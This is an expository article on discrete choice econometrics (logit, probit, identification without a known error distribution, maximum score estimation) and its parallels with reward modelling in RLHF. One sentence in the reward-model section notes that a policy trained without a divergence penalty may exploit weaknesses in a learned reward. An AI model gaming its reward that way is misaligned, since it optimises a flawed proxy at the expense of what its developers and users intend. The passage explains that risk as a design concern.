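# Recovering utility from choices when the distribution of choice errors is unknown

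## Choices as utility plus error

Discrete choice analysis is the branch of econometrics that infers what people value from their choices between separate alternatives, such as which car to buy, which occupation to enter, or whether to take the train to work. Transport planners use it to estimate what travellers would pay for a faster journey. Machine-learning researchers use the same mathematics to train AI systems on human judgements, usually about which of two outputs is better. In both fields, choices are noisy. Two people whose recorded circumstances are identical may choose differently, and one person may answer the same question differently the second time. Most applied work assumes that this noise follows a particular probability distribution. Since the 1970s, econometricians have also asked how much of people's utility they could recover without knowing that distribution.

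### A commuter with two options

Bierlaire, in *Theoretical foundations*, uses the example of a commuter who can drive or take the bus. Each option has a travel time t and a cost c, and both lower the commuter's utility, the number by which the commuter ranks the options. Add to each option an error term for whatever the observer cannot see, and the utilities are

U_car = −β₁t_car − β₂c_car + e_car

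U_bus = −β₁t_bus − β₂c_bus + e_bus

where β₁ is the weight on a minute and β₂ the weight on a dollar. This is a random utility model: the person picks the option with the highest sum of systematic utility and random error.

Only the difference between the two lines matters for the choice. Let x hold the minutes and the dollars that driving saves, let b hold the two weights, and let e be e_car − e_bus. Writing Y = 1 for driving,

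Y = 1 if x′b + e ≥ 0, and Y = 0 otherwise.

The product x′b, which econometricians call the index, is the sum of the savings, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose the bus takes 40 minutes and costs $2, while the car takes 25 minutes and costs $6. Driving saves 15 minutes but costs $4 more, so with weights of 0.2 per minute and 0.5 per dollar, the index is 3 − 2 = 1. The ratio of the weights, 40 cents a minute or $24 an hour, is the value of the commuter's time, which is often what the planner wants to know.

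### What the error stands for

Train's *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* treats the choice as fully determined. Observed and unobserved factors together cause the commuter to drive or not, and probability enters only because the researcher cannot see all of them. On this view, e includes such things as the rain that morning, a bad knee, or a dislike of one bus route. EPFL's *Choice theory* gives the econometrician Charles Manski's list of four sources of e: unrecorded attributes, tastes that vary from person to person, measurement errors, and proxies for the attributes people actually care about.

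The error term e also includes the analyst's simplifications. The commuter model gives a minute the same weight in either vehicle, an assumption Bierlaire calls debatable. If people mind a minute on a crowded bus more than a minute at the wheel, the difference goes into e, and it is larger on long routes than on short ones. Such an error is not independent of the options' features, and much of the theory depends on whether errors are independent of them.

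Lapses and changes of mood also contribute to e. A commuter may misread the timetable, tick the wrong box in a survey, or want different things on Monday and on Friday. Someone who drives because of a bad knee has chosen well by their own standards, whereas ticking the wrong box reflects no preference. The formula puts both into e without distinguishing them, which is a problem for anyone trying to infer values from choices.

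The model also doesn't distinguish people who waver from people who disagree with each other. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone imagined a single person who draws a new utility scale at random for each comparison and picks the option it ranks highest. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, pointed out that this is formally equivalent to drawing different people from a population, each with a fixed utility function, and offering each of them one choice. The equivalence made the model attractive to economists, since everyone in the population is rational in the classical sense. But it also means that researchers who observe only one choice per person cannot tell whether a 70/30 split comes from people who waver or from a population in which 70% firmly prefer one option.

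### From an error distribution to a link function

Since the observer knows x but not e, the model yields a probability of driving. The commuter drives when e ≥ −x′b, which is the same event as −e ≤ x′b. If the errors have the same distribution whatever x is, then

P(Y = 1 | x) = P(−e ≤ x′b) = G(x′b),

where G is the distribution function of −e, that is, of e_bus − e_car. G is the link function: it turns a utility difference into a choice probability. An assumption about the error distribution is therefore an assumption about the shape of this one curve. The curve climbs steeply where errors are common and flattens where they are rare. When both options' errors are independent draws from one distribution, G(−v) = 1 − G(v), so that options of equal utility split the choices evenly.

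Thurstone assumed normal errors. The difference of two independent normal errors is again normal, and the link is G(v) = Φ(v/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and σ the spread of the difference. This is the probit model. The logit model assumes instead that the difference follows the logistic distribution, whose density is exp(−z)/(1 + exp(−z))². Adding up that density over all errors above −x′b, as Train does, gives

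P(Y = 1 | x) = 1 − 1/(1 + exp(x′b)) = 1/(1 + exp(−x′b)).

A logistic difference arises when each option has its own independent error from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of an error below z is exp(−exp(−z)). Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, set out the calculation. Give the car systematic utility v and the bus w. The car's total utility has density exp(v − z)·exp(−exp(v − z)) at the value z, and the bus's total falls below z with probability exp(−exp(w − z)). Multiplying the two and integrating over every z leaves

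P(car) = exp(v) / (exp(v) + exp(w)),

which is the logit formula with v − w as the utility difference. McFadden reported a converse: among independent errors with a common distribution, only Gumbel errors produce the logit formula for choices among many options. (He called the distribution Weibull, but the formula he gave is the one that statisticians now call Gumbel.)

A psychological account can justify either link. If a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, its error tends to the normal distribution; if it is the largest of them, its error tends to the Gumbel distribution in many ordinary cases. Nobody observes which of these happens in a commuter's head, but Hamilton and colleagues note that fitted logit and probit models are usually very similar in practice. With both error distributions scaled to the same standard deviation, a commuter whose index is 1 drives with probability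 73% under the logistic link and 71% under the normal one. The relative difference is larger far from the middle. At an index of 6, the chance of taking the bus is about 1 in 400 under the logistic link and about 1 in 2,100 under the normal one. So logit versus probit matters little to a researcher whose data are mostly close choices. But the similarity between the models is not evidence that the true errors resemble either distribution, since both curves are symmetric and both assume that errors large enough to overturn a strong preference are very rare.

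### What unlimited data would settle

If a researcher could observe infinitely many commuters, the share who drive at each combination of time and cost would converge to the true probability, so the researcher would know P(Y = 1 | x) exactly for every x that occurs. A quantity is identified if those probabilities determine it uniquely, meaning that no two values of it can produce the same probabilities, even when each is paired with a different error distribution that the assumptions allow. It is partially identified if the probabilities only narrow it to a set of values.

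Identification can fail even when the link is known. Suppose every commuter in the data can save 15 minutes by paying $4 more to drive, and 73% of them drive. The logistic link converts 73% into an index of 1, which gives only one equation for the two weights, 15β₁ − 4β₂ = 1. Weights of 0.2 and 0.5 satisfy it and imply that time is worth $24 an hour, but weights of 0.1 and 0.125 also satisfy it and imply $48. A few thousand commuters on routes with different trades would help distinguish these weights, which no amount of data from the same route can do.

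Estimation, unlike identification, concerns how to compute an answer from a finite sample and how fast its error shrinks as the sample grows. Identification comes first, because no estimator can converge on the truth in every case if two different truths generate identical data. Even so, an identified quantity may need impractically large samples to estimate well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes identification as the defining challenge for econometricians, who mostly work with data they did not generate. Reinforcement-learning researchers, who train systems by trial and error against a reward, have traditionally had a simulator and worried about computing time. When they learn a reward from people, they face the same identification problem as econometricians.

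What can be identified depends on the model's assumptions. A parametric model leaves only a finite list of numbers unknown. Logit and probit with a linear index are examples, because b is the only unknown once the researcher has fixed the error distribution. In a semiparametric model, b is still a finite list, but the error distribution is an unknown function, perhaps with a mild restriction such as a median of zero. In a nonparametric model, systematic utility is also an unknown function of the features. Each step allows more explanations of the same choices. Even in a parametric model, doubling every weight in b along with the spread of the errors changes no choice, so b can be identified at best up to scale.

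Researchers usually fit a parametric model by maximum likelihood, choosing the b that makes the observed choices most probable. This b maximizes the sum of log G(x′b) over everyone who drove and log(1 − G(x′b)) over everyone who took the bus. Researchers can't compute this sum without a formula for G.

### Reward models as choice models

Now replace the commuter with a paid annotator, and the car and bus with two responses that a language model has written to the same prompt. The annotator picks the better response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model, a function r that gives each response a score, to thousands of such picks, and then train the language model to score well. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model,

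P(response 1 preferred to response 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley–Terry model in 1928 for rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. It is the logit model from the previous pages, with a reward difference in place of the commuter's x′b. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version with an arbitrary increasing link function, which becomes Bradley–Terry when the noise is Gumbel.

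Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the correspondence exact for a reward that is a weighted sum of features. The features are the numbers a neural network uses to represent a prompt and response, 4,096 of them in the language model LLaMA 7B. Fitting the reward is then a logistic regression in which x is the difference between the two responses' features and b is the vector of reward weights. Developers often go further and train the whole network on the comparisons, so that r can take almost any shape. They still assume logistic errors, whereas econometricians who doubt that assumption use the semiparametric approach, which leaves the error distribution unspecified and keeps utility simple.

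Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) modified the logistic link in an early and influential application, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots or Atari games and asked which clip was better. They fitted a neural-network reward by the Bradley–Terry likelihood, but assumed, rather than estimated, a 10% chance that the person answers at random. They reasoned that human raters make mistakes at a constant rate, even when the difference in reward is extreme. The probability of choosing a clip whose reward exceeds the other's by d is then 0.05 + 0.9/(1 + exp(−d)), which never rises above 95%. At d = 6, the chance of choosing the worse clip is about 1 in 19, compared with 1 in 400 under the plain logistic link.

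Training the policy comes next. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each response to each prompt; a language model is one. The trainers adjust it to maximise

average reward − τ × (divergence from a reference model),

where the divergence, named after Kullback and Leibler, measures how far the response probabilities have moved from those of the model before this stage, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty the policy may drift far from the reference model and exploit weaknesses in the learned reward. If the optimisation succeeds completely, each response's new probability is proportional to its old one times exp(r/τ). Another method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and fits the policy straight to the comparisons, but as Rawat shows, its loss comes from the same Bradley–Terry likelihood.

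Because of the exponential, the size of a reward gap matters as well as its sign, and the size depends on the link. If annotators prefer response A to response B 90% of the time, the same behaviour implies a reward gap of 2.2 under the plain logistic link and 2.8 under the link with 10% random answers. With τ at 0.5, training on the smaller gap multiplies the odds of A over B by 81, and training on the larger one multiplies them by 289.

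*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes the loss for reward learning as under-specified until someone chooses a model of how preferences arise. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) warns that a wrong link can bias the inferred rewards and misalign the policy. He proposes leaving the link unknown, which makes reward learning a semiparametric problem of the kind econometricians have studied for decades. In the commuter example, the question is whether the planner could still arrive at $24 an hour without knowing how the errors are distributed. For a reward model, with r in place of b, the question is likewise what the true choice probabilities still determine when the link is unknown.

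## What choices reveal when the error distribution is unknown

The planner can find the $24 without a formula for the link if the median error is zero. Suppose driving saves 15 minutes and costs $6 more than the bus. The index is then 0.2 × 15 − 0.5 × 6 = 0, so half the commuters drive, whatever the shape of the error distribution. Most people drive if the extra cost is slightly below $6 and take the bus if it is slightly above. A planner who observes enough commuters at enough prices will therefore see the majority switch at $6 for 15 minutes, or $24 an hour.

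The strength of a preference is harder to recover. If one group of commuters drives 90% of the time and another 70%, the first group has the larger index, but the planner needs to know something about the link to say how much larger. Even when the link is known, choices only partly reveal the strength of a preference.

### Scale and location

Scaling the weights and the error together changes no choice, so a logit program has to fix the error at a standard size. Its coefficients therefore measure utility relative to the spread of the errors. Suppose a second group of commuters has the same weights as the first, 0.2 per minute and 0.5 per dollar, but fills in the survey in a hurry, so that their errors have twice the spread. The program will report weights of 0.1 and 0.25 for them. The standard logistic distribution has a standard deviation of about 1.81, so one standard deviation of the error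 in a comparison is worth $3.63 for the first group and $7.26 for the second. Both groups care equally about time and money, but someone who compared the coefficients might conclude that the second cares half as much. The value of time is $24 an hour in both groups because the spread of the errors cancels when the weight on time is divided by the weight on money.

The same ambiguity arises in reward learning. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers a reward model that estimates an average score and a spread for each response, with normal errors. Multiplying all the averages and spreads by the same positive number leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A Bradley–Terry reward model avoids this ambiguity only because its designers fix the size of the noise in advance.

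Choices also don't reveal the location of utility. Adding 10 to the utilities of both the car and the bus leaves the difference between them the same, so we can't tell from choices between them whether commuting is pleasant or unpleasant. As the textbook chapter *Static Discrete Choice Models* notes, this invariance holds for any error distribution, as does the invariance to scale. In reward learning, Kallus points out, the lost constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. If a poem scores 3 and an answer about taxes scores 1, the poem isn't necessarily the better response.

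Unlike a constant added to the utility of both options, the intercept doesn't cancel, but choices alone still don't identify it. Suppose commuters enjoy driving for its own sake, so that the index is k + x′b, where k applies only to the car. Suppose also that commuters split evenly when driving saves no time and costs $2 more. If the median error is zero, k must offset the $2, which lowers the index by 1, so k = 1. But if the same errors were shifted to have a median of 0.4, a k of 0.6 would produce the same choices, and the pleasure of driving would be worth only $1.20. The choices determine only the sum of k and the median error, so a researcher has to fix the median to recover k.

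To report numbers, researchers have to choose a normalisation. The most common one fixes the size of the noise, as logit and probit do. Another sets the weight on cost to −1, so that utility is measured in dollars and the spread of the errors has to be estimated. This requires knowing that people dislike paying. A third sets the length of the vector b to 1. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) gives the worst level of a feature a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, with the noise scale as a separate parameter. To fix the location of utility, researchers usually set one option's utility or intercept to zero. This is why the statistics package Stata estimates one fewer intercept than there are alternatives.

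None of these conventions adds information. To learn the scale, a researcher needs something whose size in utility units is already known. For example, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) considers a model in which each prompt has its own unknown noise scale. It proves that comparison scores alone do not determine that scale, but that suitable fixed margins in raw reward units can.

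### Three options and a free link

Many economists have held that choices reveal only how a person ranks the options. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, trace this view, called ordinalism, and the philosopher Patrick Suppes's attempts to get around it. If choices had no noise, the ordinalists would be right about simple comparisons. A person would choose A over B every time and B over C every time, and more data would add nothing. With noise, some choices are more lopsided than others, and Suppes was interested in probabilistic choice partly because it offers a way to infer utility differences.

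Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. Assume that the same link applies to all three comparisons, and that it is symmetric and always rises but can otherwise have any shape. Since 80% is more than 70%, the utility gap between B and C must be larger than the gap between A and B. The researcher wants to know how much larger.

If we scale utility so that the B–C gap is 1 and call the A–B gap r, the A–C gap is 1 + r. The link must then pass through 50% at a gap of 0, 70% at r, 80% at 1 and 90% at 1 + r. A rising curve through those four points exists for every r between 0 and 1, and its mirror image covers the negative gaps. So even with unlimited data on these three options, we can conclude only that the ratio of the A–B gap to the B–C gap is between 0 and 1.

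The logit model gives a single ratio, 0.61, because under the logistic link a gap is the logarithm of the odds, which is 0.85 for 70% and 1.39 for 80%. The logit would also appear to fit these data well. The two gaps sum to 2.23, which implies that A should beat C 90.3% of the time. Even with the other two percentages known exactly, a researcher would need about 35,000 comparisons of A with C to tell 90.3% from 90% by two standard errors. Yet a link that implies a ratio of 0.1 can fit the same percentages exactly.

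Pairwise choices among three options can still rule out particular links. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, normal errors imply that A beats C 91.4% of the time. Errors from the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, imply 85.9%. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) defines a measure of how far a set of pairwise utilities is from adding up, and notes that the result depends on the link used to turn probabilities into utilities. The utilities may therefore fail to add up because the link is wrong or because no single utility scale can describe the preferences. If A beat C only 75% of the time, no link of this kind would fit, because the utility gap between A and C would be larger than the gap between B and C but have a lower probability.

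Cavagnaro and Regenwetter (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Induced by Strength of Preference*, give an example in which the lost information matters. A person chooses between $25 for certain, a 50% chance of $40, and a 10% chance of $100. A number, r, describes their attitude to risk and is positive for people who avoid risk and negative for people who seek it. A risk seeker with r = −0.4 and a risk avoider with r = 0.8 both rank the certain $25 first and the 10% chance last. For the risk seeker, the gap between the first and second options is about a ninth of the gap between the second and third. For the risk avoider, the first gap is only slightly smaller than the second.

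Either person could therefore produce the 70%, 80% and 90% above, each with a different link, so no amount of data on these three gambles would show whether the chooser likes risk. Assuming a logistic link, the 70% and 80% give an r of about 0.23, which is mildly risk averse. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter point out for the probit that the confidence interval around such an estimate can be very narrow in a large sample, because it reflects sampling error but not uncertainty about the link. The order of the percentages does rule out some values of r. A person with r = 1.2 would choose the $25 over the 50% chance more consistently than the 50% chance over the 10% chance, because the gap between the first two options is larger.

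The link function matters most when one option is almost always chosen. The table gives the utility gap implied by several choice probabilities, as a multiple of the gap implied by a 70% probability.

| Chosen | Logistic errors | Normal errors | Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 90% of the time | 2.6 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 99% of the time | 5.4 | 4.4 | 44 |

Very large errors are common under a Cauchy distribution, so people choose the worse option only 1% of the time when the utility gap is enormous, whereas a modest gap is enough under normal errors. If the link can be any symmetric one, the multiple for a 99% choice could be any number above 1. When a researcher fits a logit to comparisons that nearly everyone answers the same way, the estimated gap sizes come mostly from the assumed tail, and they can affect what a trained policy does.

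### How more options restore the gaps

If the same link applies to every comparison, equal choice probabilities mean equal utility gaps, so adding options can settle what three leave open. Suppose B beats a fourth option, M, 70% of the time, just as A beats B. The B–M gap then equals the A–B gap. If M also beats C 70% of the time, the B–C gap is twice the A–B gap, so the ratio of the A–B gap to the B–C gap is one half. If M beats C less than 70% of the time, the ratio is between one half and 1.

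Smaller steps narrow the range. Imagine a long series of options in which each beats the next 51% of the time. If getting from A to B takes between 21 and 22 of these steps, and getting from B to C takes between 34 and 35, the ratio of the first utility difference to the second is between 21/35 and 22/34, or 0.60 and 0.65. Steps closer to 50% would narrow it further. Counting steps doesn't require a formula for the link between utility differences and choice probabilities. It also works for lopsided choices. When one option beats another 99% of the time, a researcher can count the 70% steps between them, and will find a little over five if the errors are logistic and nearly 44 if they are Cauchy. The researcher can therefore learn the shape of the tail from the choices instead of assuming it.

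Kallus proves a version of this for reward learning. Take the true reward function and a rival that explains the same preferences with a different link. Since both have to agree on which comparisons are more lopsided, there must be a function m that never decreases and that turns each of the rival's gaps into the true gap. Now take three responses to one prompt. Let the rival's gap be u between the first and second, and v between the second and third, which makes it u + v between the first and third. The true gaps also have to add up, so

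m(u) + m(v) = m(u + v).

This is Cauchy's functional equation. Setting both gaps to zero gives m(0) = 0. Adding a gap to itself n times gives m(nv) = n·m(v), and dividing it into n equal parts gives m(v/n) = m(v)/n. Together these give m(qv) = q·m(v) for every positive rational number q. Because m never decreases, the same proportionality must hold between the rational multiples of v, so m(v) = a·v for some constant a. The rival's gaps are therefore the true gaps multiplied by a constant, and utility differences are known up to scale.

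The proof requires enough different gaps. Kallus's Theorem 3 assumes that for every gap u within the rival's range, and every sufficiently small gap v that keeps u + v in range, some prompt has three responses with those gaps. It also assumes that all three pairs can occur in the data. Small values of v are enough because larger gaps can be built up from small ones. The triples can come from different prompts because all prompts share the same link. If every prompt had only two possible responses, there would be no third gap to check, and the comparisons could show at most that m(−v) = −m(v). The theorem does not establish how many comparisons a real dataset needs.

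Gérard Debreu had worked on the same problem in 1958, starting from the choice probabilities. As Ryan (2015) explains in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, Debreu showed that two conditions guarantee a utility function u whose differences rank pairs of options in the same order as the choice probabilities. The first condition is that P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d), where P(a, b) is the probability of choosing a over b. It comes from rearranging u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) into u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d). The second is that if a is chosen over b at least 60% of the time and over c at most 60% of the time, there is some option that a is chosen over exactly 60% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. This supplies the intermediate options needed to measure utility differences. Lotteries are a natural source of them because an experimenter can mix any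 two lotteries in any proportion, while a city with one bus route and one road offers far fewer options.

The assumption of a common link is the weak point. Ryan notes that people rarely choose an option that is plainly worse in every respect, even when it is only a little worse. Almost everyone would take $10.01 over $10, although the difference in utility is tiny, while the same people may split 60/40 over two holidays that differ by much more. No single link can produce both patterns, so combining the two kinds of comparison would give incorrect measurements of utility differences.

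Adding more options also doesn't determine which scale to call utility. Baccelli and Mongin distinguish a utility function that is unique up to scale and location whatever the format from one that is unique only within a given format. Choice probabilities give the second kind. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce wrote the probability of choosing A over B as v_A/(v_A + v_B), with positive utilities v. This is the logit model with v equal to exp(u), so the two versions fit any data equally well. In the three-option example, if C's value is 1, the 80% gives B a value of 4 and the 70% gives A a value of 9.33. The A–B gap is then 1.78 times the B–C gap on Luce's scale, compared with 0.61 times on the logit scale. Researchers choose a scale by assuming that choice probabilities depend on utility differences. This assumption matters when someone averages utilities over several outcomes.

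### What each assumption about the errors buys

A common link means that the errors have the same distribution for every pair of options. In 1988, Manski examined what could be learned about the weights in a linear index, such as the commuter's, under each of five assumptions about the errors. Some are weaker than a common link and one is stronger. The second, third and fourth results below hold only if times and costs vary widely enough.

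| Assumption about the errors | What unlimited data settle |
|---|---|
| The mean is zero, whatever the features | Nothing |
| The median, or another chosen quantile, is zero, whatever the features | The weights and the intercept, up to scale |
| The distribution depends on the features only through the index | The weights, up to scale and sign |
| The distribution is the same whatever the features | The weights, up to scale, and the intercept if the error's centre is fixed |
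| The same, and the distribution is known | The weights and the intercept, in the units of the known distribution |

The result in the first row differs from ordinary regression, where errors with a mean of zero are enough to recover the weights. In regression, the researcher observes a quantity, such as hours worked, that shifts with the size of the error. A choice shows only whether the total was above or below zero, so an error just large enough to change the choice looks the same as a much larger one. The sizes of the errors can therefore be set to give a mean of zero for any weights.

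Among commuters who can save 15 minutes by paying $4 more, 73% drive, and their true index is 1. Weights of 0.2 and 2, which would value time at $6 an hour, give them an index of −5 instead. These weights still fit the 73% share if the error is 6 with probability 0.73 and about −16.2 with probability 0.27. The first value makes people drive, the second makes them take the bus, and the mean is zero. Smoothing the two values into a continuous distribution doesn't affect the argument. An error distribution can be constructed this way separately for every combination of time and cost, so every set of weights fits the data.

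If the error must have a median of zero, its distribution can't be chosen to fit every proposed index. With an index of −5, a commuter drives only if the error is at least 5, which can happen at most half the time. Since 73% drive, the proposal fails. In general, the majority drives exactly when the index is positive, so each trade of money for time that commuters face puts a bound on the value of time. If a majority pays $4 to save 15 minutes, that value is above $16 an hour. If only 27% will pay $6 to save 10 minutes, it is below $36 an hour. More trades tighten the bounds, which hold even if the spread of the errors differs by route.

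The third assumption, which Manski called index sufficiency, allows the errors to depend on the index, for example by being more spread out when it is large, but on nothing else. Combinations of time and cost that give the same index therefore give the same share of drivers. With the commuter's weights, saving five more minutes at an extra cost of $2 leaves both the index and the share unchanged. A planner who sees this throughout the data can infer that commuters value time at $24 an hour. But the share no longer has to rise with the index, so weights of −0.2 and −0.5, paired with the mirror image of the curve, fit just as well. The planner therefore cannot tell whether commuters want more time or money.

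Full independence removes that doubt, because the link then has to rise with the index. It also lets the planner recover the link up to scale. Saving 30 minutes for $8 has twice the index of saving 15 minutes for $4 whatever the weights are, so the shares who drive at one, two and three times a given trade trace out the link. With logistic errors, the planner would see 73%, 88% and 95%. The index doesn't have to be linear for this to work. *Binary Response with Bounded Median Dependence* (Tang, 2008) cites a 1992 result by the econometrician Rosa Matzkin that choice probabilities can determine both an unknown utility function and the error distribution, apart from a location constant, if the errors are independent and the utility function obeys shape restrictions such as homogeneity. Like linearity, homogeneity can fix how much the index changes when a trade is doubled.

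If the error distribution is also known, the features need very little variety. With logistic errors, the 73% who pay $4 to save 15 minutes and the 27% who pay $6 to save 10 minutes give two equations, 15β₁ − 4β₂ = 1 and 10β₁ − 6β₂ = −1, whose only solution is β₁ = 0.2 and β₂ = 0.5. If the errors are assumed only to have a zero median, the same percentages leave the value of time anywhere between $16 and $36 an hour. The assumed distribution substitutes for data on trades that nobody observed, so if it is wrong, the planner can get a precise but incorrect answer.

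The median restriction and full independence both allow us to recover a linear index up to scale, but they differ sharply when the index can take any shape. Under a zero median alone, each comparison may have its own link between utility gap and choice probability, so two 70% choices may reflect different gaps, and we can no longer use choice probabilities to compare gap sizes. Kallus notes that any index with the same sign as the true one in every comparison is then equally consistent with the data. We can still recover the commuter's value of time because the linear formula ties each trade to all the others. A, B and C have no recorded features to connect them, so a zero median reveals only their ranking.

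## Maximum score estimation under a zero-median error

Assuming only that the median error is zero is a weak assumption. It requires that, on every route, the unseen influences on a commuter are as likely to favour the car as the bus, but they can be stronger on some routes than on others, and their distribution can otherwise have any shape. Manski and Thompson (1985), in *Operational Characteristics of Maximum Score Estimation*, pointed out that applied researchers always assumed a particular family of error distributions and, with few exceptions, the same distribution for everyone. They considered such strong assumptions unnecessary for recovering the weights.

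Maximum score estimation came from Manski's doctoral thesis. In *The ET Interview* (Tamer, 2019), Manski said that everyone, including McFadden, had seen the logit's error distribution as a computational convenience. But his main motive was curiosity about why maximum likelihood works and whether other sensible objectives would work too. He chose the objective "Give yourself a point if you predict correctly." In *Maximum score estimation of the stochastic utility model of choice*, Manski (1975) assumed that the options' errors were independent draws from one unknown distribution, and mentioned only in passing that a zero median is enough when there are two options. In *Semiparametric analysis of discrete response*, Manski (1985) based the method on the zero-median assumption instead and proved that its estimates converge to the true weights.

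The method relies on the majority driving exactly when the index x′b is positive. A commuter drives when e ≥ −x′b. If the index is positive, this condition holds for all errors above zero, which make up half the probability, and also for errors between −x′b and zero, so the probability of driving is more than half. If the index is negative, the condition excludes some errors above zero, so the probability is less than half. Besides the zero median, this requires only that errors close to zero can occur.

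The spread of the errors affects the size of the majority but not which option the majority chooses. With an index of 1 and logistic errors, a fivefold increase in the spread reduces the share who drive from 73% to 55%, which is still a majority.

### When errors favour neither side

Komarova (2026), in *Quantile Restrictions, Revealed Rankings, and the Limits of Multinomial Choice*, works out which kinds of behaviour produce a threshold of one half. Suppose people choose the option with the higher utility, and swapping the car's error with the bus's would leave the joint distribution of the errors unchanged. Then e_car − e_bus has the same distribution as e_bus − e_car, so its median is zero. The errors can be correlated, as when a snowstorm slows both the car and the bus, and their spread can depend on the route.

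People can also make mistakes without moving the threshold. If some commuters toss a fair coin instead of comparing the options, the shares move towards 50% but never cross it. Christiano and colleagues had to assume a rate of random answers, but an analyst who relies on the median doesn't need to know that rate, and the rate can differ between comparisons.

Inattention does move the threshold when more people overlook one option than the other. Suppose 20% of commuters never think of taking the bus, while the rest compare both options. When the index is zero, that 20% and half of the remaining 80% choose the car, or 60% in total. Komarova shows that, in general, the threshold is ½ + (γ₁ − γ₀)/2, where γ₁ is the share of people who consider only the car and γ₀ the share who consider only the bus. If the errors are logistic, a planner who still looked for the 50% point would find it at about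 $7 for 15 minutes instead of $6, and would put the value of time at $28 an hour instead of $24.

The planner might notice the problem by looking at extreme prices, because at least 20% of these commuters will drive however much it costs. If the share who drive came close to 100% at one extreme and 0% at the other, that would rule out this kind of inattention. In reward learning, some annotators may pick whichever response appears first. If the developer randomises the order, these annotators are equally likely to pick either response. Randomising doesn't help with annotators who skim and pick the longer response, because their lapses still favour one response, and which one depends on the pair being compared.

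### Counting correct predictions

A candidate b predicts that a commuter will drive if x′b is at least zero and take the bus otherwise. Its score is the number of correct predictions,

S(b) = Σ [Y·1(x′b ≥ 0) + (1 − Y)·1(x′b < 0)],

where the sum runs over the commuters and 1(·) equals one if the condition in brackets holds and zero if it doesn't. The maximum score estimate is the b with the highest score, or all of them if several tie.

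Take six commuters, each of whom can save time by paying more to drive.

| Minutes saved | Extra cost | Price per hour saved | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | $2 | $8 | Car |
| 20 | $4 | $12 | Bus |
| 15 | $4 | $16 | Car |
| 12 | $4 | $20 | Car |
| 10 | $5 | $30 | Bus |
| 10 | $6 | $36 | Bus |

If commuters dislike paying, a candidate's predictions depend only on the value of time it implies. It predicts the car when the price per hour is below that value and the bus when the price is above it. A value of $10 an hour gets four of the six choices right, because it wrongly predicts the bus for the commuters who paid $16 and $20. The score changes only when the value of time passes one of the six prices.

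| Value of time, per hour | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Below $8 | 3 |
| $8 to $12 | 4 |
| $12 to $16 | 3 |
| $16 to $20 | 4 |
| $20 to $30 | 5 |
| $30 to $36 | 4 |
| Above $36 | 3 |

Every value between $20 and $30 predicts five of the six choices correctly, so the estimate is the whole interval. No value predicts all six, because one commuter, perhaps with a bad knee, turned down a trade at $12 an hour while others accepted worse ones. Maximum score deducts one point for this choice and would deduct the same if the trade had been at $1 an hour. Under the logit likelihood, the penalty would grow with the distance from the threshold.

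In a large sample, the true weights score highest on average. If a share p of commuters drives at some combination of time and cost, predicting the car there earns p points per commuter and predicting the bus earns 1 − p. The true weights always predict the majority's choice. Weights that predict the minority's choice score |2p − 1| points less per commuter. For example, a value of time of $30 an hour wrongly predicts the car when driving saves 15 minutes and costs $7 more. With the earlier weights and logistic errors, only 38% of commuters drive in that case, so predicting the car scores about a quarter of a point less per commuter than predicting the bus.

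Maximising the score minimises the number of classification errors, the usual goal of a program that sorts cases into two groups. *Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming* (Horowitz and Lee, 2025) gives a version for other thresholds that weights the two kinds of error differently. If 20% of commuters never consider the bus, so that the threshold is 60%, wrongly predicting the car has a weight of 0.6 and wrongly predicting the bus has a weight of 0.4. Predicting the car then gives the lower expected weighted error only when more than 60% of commuters drive.

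*Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand* (Rosen and Ura, 2024) shows that the score can also be interpreted as a likelihood. For a given b, suppose we choose the error distributions that make the data as probable as possible while keeping the median at zero. These distributions can make an observed choice certain if b predicts it correctly, but at most 50% likely if b predicts it wrongly. The likelihood is therefore ½ raised to the number of wrong predictions, so any b that maximizes the score also maximizes the likelihood.

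To test the benefit of the weaker assumption, Manski and Thompson compared maximum score with logit on simulated choices, with 1,000 trials of each design. In one design, the index was 1 + z, where z was the only feature, and the spread of the errors grew exponentially with z. The share choosing the first option rose until z reached zero, then fell towards one half but stayed above it. When most values of z were above zero, logit estimated a negative weight on z, although the true weight was positive, and a larger sample would not have corrected the sign. Across the experiments with this pattern of choice errors, logit's root mean square estimation error was between 1.1 and 5.2 times that of maximum score.

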